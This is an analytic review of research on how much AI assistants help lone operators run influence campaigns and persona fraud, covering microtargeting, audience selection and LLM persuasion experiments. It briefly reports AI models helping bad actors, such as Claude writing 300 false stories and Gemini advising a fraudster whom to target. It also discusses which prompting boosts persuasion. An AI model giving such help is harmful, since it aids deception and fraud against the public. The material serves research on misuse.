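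## The view that AI adds little because audiences are hard to reach

The internet was full of lies, propaganda and flattering strangers long before chatbots, and most people ignored nearly all of it. Sceptics conclude that an operator's main difficulty is getting people to pay attention and then to trust what they see, and that an assistant provides neither attention nor trust. If they are right, the Bangladeshi man who got 300 false stories from Claude still faced the harder task of getting people to read and believe them.

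Researchers developed this argument to answer fears about political misinformation, and some of it fits persona fraud badly.

### Supply, quality and personalisation

The best-known statement of this view is *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), which challenged the common fears that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and personalise it to each reader.

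On quantity, they argue that a larger supply of misinformation raises consumption only if people want more than they can already find. They see no sign that people do. Misinformation is free and abundant, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumes most. These users have no special access to it, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, so they seek it out. Conspiracy theories are about equally available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply. People's attention is also limited, so a new false story mostly competes with old ones for it.

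The authors point out that propagandists have long been able to improve the quality of their fakes with Photoshop but often don't bother. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help journalists. Because reliable news is so much more common, the authors estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

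A model can write a different message for every reader, but it doesn't change the cost of delivering them. According to the paper, the cost of reaching people is the remaining bottleneck. It adds that tailored political advertising had shown small effects at best, and that the models of 2023 knew little about individual readers.

The argument about quantity is convincing for public posts, but it depends on demand already being met. That is a reasonable assumption for political rumours but not for companionship. A lonely man can easily find false stories about immigrants, but not an attractive woman who answers his messages every day. The paper mentions chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation only in a footnote, which calls the idea entirely speculative and leaves it out of the analysis. The Chinese dating studio has since befriended people on a large scale, although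 it did so to sell message credits rather than to spread political opinions.

The paper's evidence also came mostly from rich democracies and could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. The two lone political operators described above targeted Bangladesh and Kenya.

### The 78 election deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, tested a similar argument against the elections of 2024. Their essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) reviews every case in WIRED's database of political AI use. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, many of which were ordinary campaigning, such as a candidate translating a speech. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar material without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred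 dollars.

In one case, a recorded phone call used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A human impersonator could have made the same recording. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the 2024 American election, found that material edited or mislabelled without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

This is good evidence that AI was not essential to those particular fakes. It is weaker evidence about lone operators, because a few hundred dollars is much harder for a student to find than for a campaign. At the part-time pay Sam expected in India, $300 would have been three months' wages. The estimate is also for a single item, while a persona needs new pictures every week. Even at $20 each, 300 stories would cost $6,000.

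Kapoor and Narayanan left fraud out of their argument. Four of the 78 cases were scams, which they call a different problem, partly because more sophisticated videos could make a scam more convincing.

### What the sceptics have said since

Models have improved greatly since 2023, and the sceptics have changed part of their case. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) accept that conversations with language models can significantly change people's opinions. They also now assume that cheaper production will help dishonest publishers more than honest ones, which weakens the earlier point about AI helping journalists. They still call attention "the main bottleneck", and they put more weight on trust. They argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

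Proponents of this view also doubt that artificial companions will change people's politics, since people rarely change their political views much to match those of a long-term partner. This is a reasonable point about political personas, but it has little bearing on fraud, since people do give money to partners they disagree with.

Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute, restated the argument after a large persuasion study by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he grants that the most advanced models persuade people but notes that the study's participants were paid to talk to them. Altay's preprint *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?*, later published as *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (2026), argues that people see less misinformation and are less gullible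 than is often assumed.

Other researchers reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025, *Why misinformation must not be ignored*). Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, answer that polarisation and mistrust make misinformation appealing, not the reverse. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that each can reinforce the other. If Altay and Mercier are right, even a widely read political persona may change very little.

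### Seven tweets from one prompt

The best field evidence for the sceptics comes from Rybar ("fisherman"), a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI described a set of ChatGPT accounts that wrote and translated material for Rybar, and named the operation "Fish Food". The main user also generated batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar.

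This user once got seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because of this contrast, OpenAI attributes the tweets' reach to the popularity of the accounts.

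This resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to vary one thing and hold others steady. The same user produced all the tweets with the same model and prompt, so a difference in skill or tools can't explain why one got thousands of times as many views as another. The most obvious difference was the account that posted each tweet.

But nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. Their wording varied, and whoever distributed them may have given the best one to the account with the most followers. The accounts probably also differed in when they posted and how active their followers were. OpenAI gives figures only for the top and bottom tweets, and it counted followers on 26 January 2026, which may have been well after the tweets appeared.

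A rough calculation suggests that follower counts explain most, but not all, of the gap. The small account got about 7 views for every 100 followers, and the large one about 25. At the small account's rate, the large account would have got around 41,000 views. Its actual total was three or four times that, perhaps because X's recommendations favour big accounts or because its tweet was better.

More basically, the case cannot show how much AI helped, because AI wrote all six tweets and so cannot explain the differences between them. Measuring its help would require a comparison with tweets written by people and posted from the same accounts. Fish Food does show that AI-written text will not attract an audience by itself, which is a serious problem for a lone operator whose new account looks more like the one with 827 followers. If the 600,000 followers came from years of regular posting,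 which Fish Food does not establish, then content did eventually produce an audience, and an assistant could help someone keep posting for that long.

### Old playbooks

OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the people behind the more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024 were "building AI into their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI". It said they were using AI to carry out old methods more efficiently.

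OpenAI can read prompts that outside researchers never see, so its judgement deserves some weight. But it also has an interest in this reading, because it sells the product and would face blame if that product made fraud or propaganda much more effective. In the same document, OpenAI makes another flattering comparison, estimating that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them.

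Even if the judgement is accurate, it mainly describes experienced groups such as scam centres, which already have a workflow to add AI to. A beginner may be using the assistant to build that workflow. The judgement also dates from October 2025, and the Chinese dating studio that Anthropic described the following year looks much more like a business designed around AI.

### Three replies

Critics of the sceptical view can point out that a new account no longer needs followers to be seen, because recommendation feeds show people posts from accounts they have never heard of. Jessica Foster's rapid growth is the clearest example, since Sam's claims about how many views Emily received are inconsistent.

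*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) provides some broader evidence for this. It examined misinformation posts and defined a post as viral if its retweets, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month and format. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among image posts generally, and the figure for video was 1.25. An AI-generated image therefore had only about a 1.6% chance of going viral, compared with 1% for image posts generally. Popular accounts may have posted more of the AI images, in which case the accounts could explain the difference, as in Fish Food.

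AI might still help an operator by making it easier to post more. If every post had an independent 1% chance of taking off, someone who made 10 posts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and someone who made 200 would have about an 87% chance. Real posts are not independent, because a feed will probably show an account to fewer people after users ignore its earlier posts. The gain is therefore smaller than in this example, though not necessarily zero.

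Even content that reaches a large audience may have little effect. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 false or misleading items that the charity Full Fact had checked, many of them only probably AI-generated. Twenty-two had passed a million views, but the researchers judged that more than half of those had little or no potential for consequences. The sample shows that a large audience is possible for AI content, but not how often it occurs, because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims.

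A second reply is that fraud needs only a few victims. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation succeeds mostly with people who already agree with it, but that limit doesn't hinder a fraudster. Fraudsters still need some minimum reach. If one viewer in a hundred paid, a post with 57 views would more likely than not bring in no payments.

The last reply is that strategic advice might solve the distribution problem. OpenAI thinks a scam's method of distribution plays a significant role in its success, however much AI the scammers use. That method is a strategic choice, and a beginner may choose badly. *Generative propaganda* disputes the sceptics' emphasis on quality, cost and distribution, and argues that social context is a key bottleneck on whether content resonates or spreads. An assistant that understands a community's tastes could help with that. But advice doesn't supply followers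 or advertisements, and most people already know that these help.

### Where evidence could decide

The three views disagree largely about facts that researchers can measure, such as the value of targeting. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which tailoring political messages to more than a few traits brought diminishing returns. If choosing the audience also makes little difference, strategic advice can't help an influence operator much, but if some audiences respond several times as strongly as others, a good suggestion about which to target could help a great deal.

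Researchers also disagree about how persuasive AI-written messages are. Simon and Altay suggested in 2025 that models might persuade better when the evidence supports their claims, which would put liars at a disadvantage. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that models have a strong ability to promote falsehood as well as truth. That finding removes some of the reassurance, but persuading people through conversation still requires them to take part. Trials would be more informative if they counted the people who scroll past or stop replying.

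Researchers could test whether content or reach is the main limit on these operations by starting new accounts with no followers, randomly assigning them AI-made or human-made content, and comparing how many people each account reached. Takedown reports are rougher evidence, but they would count against the sceptics if they showed many operations building large audiences without existing followers, paid promotion or help from established media.

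All three views depend on what operators would have done without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would cost to make the same fakes by other means, but not whether a particular operator would have paid that much or had the same idea. Trials that give an AI assistant to only some beginners can measure directly how much it helps.

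## How much choosing and targeting an audience adds

When Gemini advised Sam to target conservatives, it was helping him with audience selection. Most well-known microtargeting experiments do not test that kind of advice. Microtargeting means using personal data to send different people different messages, so it combines choosing the recipients with tailoring the message to them. But researchers normally recruit one sample, show everyone in it a message, and vary only how well the message fits the reader, which measures tailoring. To measure audience selection, they would have to keep the message the same and vary who received it.

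The two methods work under different conditions. Suppose an operator has two posts, X and Y, and could show them to audience A or audience B. The table gives two imaginary sets of results, in percentage points of opinion change.

| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| If A is easier to persuade: audience A | 5 | 5 |
| If A is easier to persuade: audience B | 1 | 1 |
| If tastes differ: audience A | 4 | 2 |
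| If tastes differ: audience B | 2 | 4 |

If audience A is simply easier to persuade, tailoring doesn't help, but an operator who can reach only one audience does five times better by choosing A. If the audiences instead prefer different posts, tailoring helps because the right post does twice as well as the wrong one, and an operator who has the right post for each audience does equally well with either. An experiment could therefore find no benefit from tailoring even among people who differ greatly in how easy they are to persuade.

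### Advertisements matched to personality

The most famous evidence for large effects comes from advertising. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used people's likes as a proxy. For example, people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverts.

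The largest campaign advertised a beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90), though no more likely to click on the ad. The matching ads brought in 238 purchases, about 15 per 100,000 women reached, and the mismatched ads brought in 152, about 10 per 100,000. The matching and mismatched ads each cost about £1,900 to show.

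The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness to experience, which is roughly a taste for novelty. Matching the ad to people's openness made them 1.31 times as likely to install the app, but the benefit came entirely from the less open group. The more open group installed it slightly less often after seeing the ad written for them, though that difference could easily be chance. In the third campaign, a game company had already chosen its audience, which turned out to be strongly introverted. An ad offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day got about 1.15 times as many installs per person reached as the company's usual ad, which promised intense action.

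Only the third campaign compared a tailored ad with an ordinary one. The other two compared ads written for the audience's personality with ads written for the opposite personality, so their results include the harm from a bad match as well as the benefit of a good one.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not shown the ads to comparable people. When an advertiser chooses an audience, Facebook's delivery system still decides which members see each ad, and it favours those who are likely to respond. The introverts who saw one ad may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the other. In the crossword campaign, the ad written for open people reached more than three times as many open people as less open ones, while the other ad reached about one and a half times as many. Different budgets might explain this gap, but so might Facebook's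 delivery system.

Later work suggests that the problem is common. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on Meta's platforms. If the viewers of each version were alike, about 5% of the comparisons between them would show a statistically significant difference by chance, but 25% did. The imbalance shrank when both versions had identical settings, but the researchers found only 20 advertisers' tests that met their strictest conditions. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time. The researchers describe the uneven delivery as intentional, because it lets advertisers see how a campaign will perform in ordinary use. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) is more critical of the tests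 as evidence of cause and effect, but recommends them for predicting which ad will do best on the same platform.

How much credit an assistant's advice deserves for a sale depends on whether the sale came from a well-written ad or from Facebook's choice of viewers, though an operator would not care which. Anyone who buys advertising gets some audience selection from the platform, even if no assistant has suggested an audience.

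### Tailored political messages

One of the better results for political targeting comes from a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first divided more than 23,000 people into groups that watched different video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or no ad. They used the participants' answers to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. In a second phase, with over 5,000 participants, some people saw the ad the model picked for them and others saw the ad that had done best overall.

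Choosing which ad to show each person by one characteristic, such as their party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using up to four characteristics did no better. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

This finding somewhat favors niche advice, because an operator who knows only that the audience is conservative might already have most of the available benefit. But the researchers could match ads to people only because they had first tested the ads on thousands of others. An assistant has no such results for a new persona and must guess from general knowledge. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, also notes that a company selling products can see who buys and adjust its targeting, whereas political campaigns struggle to learn whose minds they changed.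 A fraudster, like the company, can see who pays and adjust.

Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a similar method with five ads attacking Joe Biden and found that optimised allocation of the ads moved opinion by 8.7 points. This effect is unusually large for political advertising, and it comes from a single online survey during the 2020 election.

Tailoring has generally done worse when a language model writes a new message for each reader. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Some people read messages written for their real political and demographic characteristics, some read messages written for false ones, and others read the best message the model could write without personal data. Among 8,587 people, correctly tailored messages moved opinion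 by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which covers two experiments with nearly 3,700 Americans, one about immigration and the other about what schools should teach. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes the four treatments. Some participants read a generic paragraph arguing against their view, and some read one the model had written using their demographic details. Others debated with the model for six turns, or answered reflective questions meant to help them persuade themselves. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither the personal details nor the conversations were detectably more persuasive than the generic paragraph. Experiments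 of this size would probably not detect a gain of half a point, so they rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

Other researchers have found a benefit, usually when they matched messages to personality or other psychological traits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants that ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found a small advantage for political ads that matched the reader's personality. In a simulation, matching persuaded about 2,490 more people for every 100,000 who saw an ad. For an account with 15,000 followers, as Emily Hart may have had at her peak, that would be about 370 people, but only if every follower saw the ad and the operator knew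 each one's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage remained even when people saw pop-up warnings.

### The Levers study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger experiment, large enough to measure small effects precisely. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, a model tried to persuade the participant to adopt a set position on one issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

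The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, they put the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions. In another, they trained the model on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine further details, such as age and party. In the third, they trained a second model to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalising added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect that was 8.5 points without it. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

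Most of the other changes that the researchers tested did more.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalising | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Picking the best of several replies, developers' finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
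| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports a gain of up to 51% from post-training, the extra training a model gets after its basic training. That figure probably refers to one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from about 6 points to 9. The method used a second model to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the best one. A lone operator using an ordinary assistant can't easily copy this, and it helped much less with models that companies had already trained thoroughly. The 27% gain from a better instruction is available to anyone.

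The facts-and-evidence instruction worked by making the models include more information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, a kind of tailoring, was less effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. More information also meant more errors. For the newer of two versions of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect.

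Conversation mattered far more than personal data. Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversation may also help explain why personalising added so little. People reveal a good deal about what they think as they talk, and any competent chatbot responds to it, so the model without personal data was already tailoring to some extent. But tailoring also often added little in the experiments with single messages, where this explanation doesn't apply.

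Richer data might help more than age and party do. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of people wearing virtual reality headsets. With this information, the chatbot moved opinions 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale. But the study had only 24 participants, the true effect could plausibly be as low as 0.06, and a persona operator cannot collect these measurements from strangers.

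### Why one debate experiment found more

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, seems to conflict with these findings. They had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents demographic details about the person they were debating. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 with these details outpersuaded a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. On the experiment's main measure, the odds that participants would agree more strongly with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when they faced GPT-4 with these details than when they faced a human without them.

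That comparison combines the benefit of the details with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. Without the details, GPT-4 still did somewhat better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, which is smaller and less certain than the headline figure.

Reporting the result in odds also makes it look larger. If 30 people in 100 would agree more strongly after debating a human, raising the odds by 81% brings the number to about 44, not 54. The confidence interval of 26% to 161% corresponds to about 35 to 53 people. Somebody can also move up one step on a five-point scale without changing their mind much, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured the average distance moved on a 100-point scale.

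Chance may explain some of the remaining gap. Salvi's team split their 900 participants across 12 conditions, or about 75 in each, while the Levers study had enough people to estimate the effect of personalising to within about a fifth of a point. The two results are compatible if personalising has a small effect and Salvi's sample happened to show a large one.

### Donation appeals and wrong guesses

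An experiment in which participants can give away money is closer to persona fraud than an opinion survey is, even if the sums are tiny. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 Americans in each. Participants read six posts from cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited someone with the opposite traits.

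In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of nearly a quarter. The second experiment reused the model's posts but had different human writers, who were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, with a prize for the posts that raised most. The change of writers may have contributed to the gain, though the data do not show that the gain was confined to their posts.

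Wrong guesses about the reader lowered ratings mainly for the model's posts. In the second experiment, readers rated its generic and personalised posts almost identically, at 4.94 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale, but gave only 4.55 to posts meant for the opposite sort of reader. Ratings of human-written posts did not fall in this way. Perhaps the model followed its instructions more thoroughly, which made the mismatch more obvious to, for example, a young atheist who received an appeal for elderly churchgoers. Donations were less affected, since mismatched posts as a whole raised about as much as generic ones in that experiment.

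Meguellati and colleagues found a similar pattern in advertising. People liked AI-written and human-written ads about equally when both were tailored to the viewer's personality, but they preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time when both used general methods of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority. These results came from separate experiments, so they don't prove that models are worse at tailoring.

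An example shows what this means for an operator. Suppose a generic message moves opinion by 3 points and a correctly tailored one by 3.5. The gain is 0.5 points, or 17%. Now suppose that a message tailored to the wrong sort of person moves opinion by only 2.5 points:

average gain = (share of correct guesses × 0.5) − (share of wrong guesses × 0.5)

An operator who guesses correctly 80% of the time gains 0.3 points on average, or 10%. At 60% the gain is 0.1 points, or about 3%, and at 50% there is no gain. A lone operator who sees only a username and a profile picture will often guess wrong. In a public post, the operator can tailor the message only to the typical follower.

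### Choosing an audience for profit

Tailoring a sales pitch mainly raises the conversion rate. Choosing a different audience can also change how many people the pitch reaches and how much each buyer pays. Choosing the audience can therefore be worth much more than tailoring the pitch, if audiences differ in these ways and the operator can tell which is better.

The campaigns by Matz and colleagues provide a rough test because they showed the same ads to different audiences. For the beauty retailer, the choice of audience hardly mattered. Across both kinds of ad, about 12 introverts and 13 extraverts per 100,000 bought something. In the crossword campaign, the ad written for people who disliked novelty led 0.96% of them to install the app, compared with 0.54% of the more open group, so choosing the better audience raised installs per person reached by almost 80%. The other ad did slightly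 better with the more open group, at 0.48% against 0.41%.

In these figures, choosing the audience adds anywhere from almost nothing to 80%, depending on the product and the ad. The objection about Facebook's delivery applies here too. On the other hand, people who differ in openness may still have similar incomes and habits, while retired American conservatives and Indian men in their twenties, for example, probably differ much more.

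In a more recent experiment, reported in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else, and clicks on ads fell by a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers randomised the replacement, so Facebook's delivery system can't explain the result. This is good evidence that matching offers to people matters commercially. But Facebook did the matching, using data that neither an operator nor a chatbot has, and people who click on an ad don't necessarily buy anything.

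The closest criminal example is affinity fraud, which exploits a shared identity such as religion, ethnicity or profession. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, found many of his victims through Jewish charities and social clubs. Members of a close community tend to trust one another and may bring in their friends, so a shared identity can raise both the conversion rate and the number of people reached. Emily Hart's support for Trump may have worked similarly.

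Cases like Madoff's show that swindlers find shared identity useful, but not how much it adds, because nobody knows how much the same swindler would have raised from strangers. Madoff also belonged to the community he exploited and had spent decades making contacts in it, which a chatbot can't give to an outsider even if it can describe the community.

There is even less evidence for Gemini's claims about the wealth and loyalty of older conservative men. The claim about wealth is plausible because older people have had longer to save, but this applies equally to older liberals. Men who are loyal to a politician may not keep paying an invented nurse. Checking the advice would require data on what share of each group pays for personas, how much they spend and how long they stay. The closest available evidence is a rough comparison with Sam's liberal character, which failed.

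None of these experiments compares a model's choice of audience with a beginner's. Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone by giving beginners a legal product to sell and letting only half of them consult an assistant when choosing an audience. They could then spend the same advertising budget on each choice and compare sales.

### What small tailoring effects mean for niche advice

The small effects of tailoring are strong evidence against the fear that an AI model with a few personal details can write something irresistible to each reader. They are also evidence against spending much time on such messages. They are much weaker evidence against choosing a particular niche, because most of the experiments did not vary the audience. Niche advice provides roughly a single fact about a group, such as its party, and in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues that was enough to get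 the whole benefit of tailoring.

Figures from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that some people are moved more than others, so advice on choosing an audience may still help an influence operation even though personalising adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that personalising can only work if people respond differently to different messages, and they take their small result as a sign that people respond much alike. Choosing an audience would also add little if everyone moved by a similar amount. But the average conversation moved participants by 9.4 points overall, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a person who already rates a statement at 90 can rise by only 10 points. Even so, the difference of nearly 6 points is more than ten times the gain from personalising.

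*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on digital platforms usually reports average effects and often neglects differences between targeted groups. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected subgroups differently. Similarly, American election campaigns that contact voters directly persuade almost nobody on average. One of the rare exceptions is when a campaign facing an unusually unpopular opponent invests heavily in finding persuadable voters.

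The best audience for an influence operator may therefore be people who disagree, but they are also less likely to follow the persona or listen to her. Participants in the Levers study were paid to take part, while Emily's liberal visitors came to argue. If an assistant recommends the most persuadable audience, the operator may not be able to reach it.

Fraud doesn't have this problem, because the people most willing to pay are often glad to be found. A fraudster can learn very little from tailoring experiments about which group that is, so the value of good niche advice is unknown and could be large. But it is roughly capped at the cost of finding the same audience by trial and error. In the crossword campaign, showing the better ad to both audiences cost about $500 and revealed a difference far too big to be chance. A quarter of that, about $125, would probably have been enough. Paying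 customers are much rarer than people who install an app, so a persona operator would need to spend more or wait longer. For a student who expected to earn $100 a month, free advice that avoided even one such test would be worth having if it was right.

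## How well AI-written messages and conversations persuade or deceive

Most researchers have compared a model's writing with that of people such as paid online workers, professional canvassers or champion debaters, rather than with what a lone operator would have written. The results depend on the format. Models have roughly matched human writers at single messages and beaten human experts in conversation, but a model that inserted political arguments into ordinary chatbot use had very little effect.

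### Single messages

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models directly with people, with 17,422 participants in all. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is no detectable difference. On a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point, and the top of the interval would be just over two points.

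This average combines single messages and conversations. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages, but conversations supplied more than half of the participants. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Model, subject and format made no detectable difference when analysed separately, but together they accounted for 82% of the real variation between results. In the combined analysis, AI did clearly worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations.

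The researchers warn that this explanation may be an artefact, because they estimated six numbers from only 12 results. The warning is credible because the disadvantage of single messages grew tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.49 standard deviations, once they adjusted for model and subject, and GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4. All the GPT-3 results came from single messages, and all the Claude results came from conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of conversation from the effects of model and subject.

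*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), one of the seven studies, tested articles written by GPT-3. The articles were highly persuasive, but they matched real foreign propaganda only when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions, weeded out the weaker articles, or did both. An operator who couldn't write good English propaganda would probably have struggled to do this work well. The study is now mostly of historical interest because current models need much less of this help.

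The meta-analysis covers only work available by May 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. This comparison does not measure uplift, because a lone operator working without a model would not have written a standard campaign advertisement.

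Where models only tie with the human writers in these studies, they don't improve the writing of an operator who is already that good, but they could help a lot if the operator writes badly or in a second language. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that people were more open to opposing views when they thought an AI had written the argument, because they saw it as more objective. A persona gives up this small apparent advantage, since its followers are supposed to think that a young woman wrote its messages.

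### Conversation against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or a model, so these conversations resemble those with a persona more than most persuasion experiments do. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

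The researchers sought out skilled human opponents as well as ordinary ones. They started with randomly chosen online workers, then ran a knockout tournament among 1,154 others and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

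| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved by humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points, and slightly more in the experiment with the coached debaters. They outperformed the humans on all ten issues, and the researchers estimated that none of the 275 humans was more persuasive. The coaching let debaters talk to the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the model would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

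The first two rows of the table are the most useful for estimating uplift, because a lone operator is unlikely to be a world champion debater. An operator no more persuasive than the average online worker would move a willing listener nearly three times as far by having the model conduct the conversation. One as persuasive as the tournament's best would gain much less, though still a good deal.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

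The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while the models' averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers shortened a model's replies to about 51 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds each. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The models' advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information rather than from understanding people better. The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost all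 the differences in persuasiveness.

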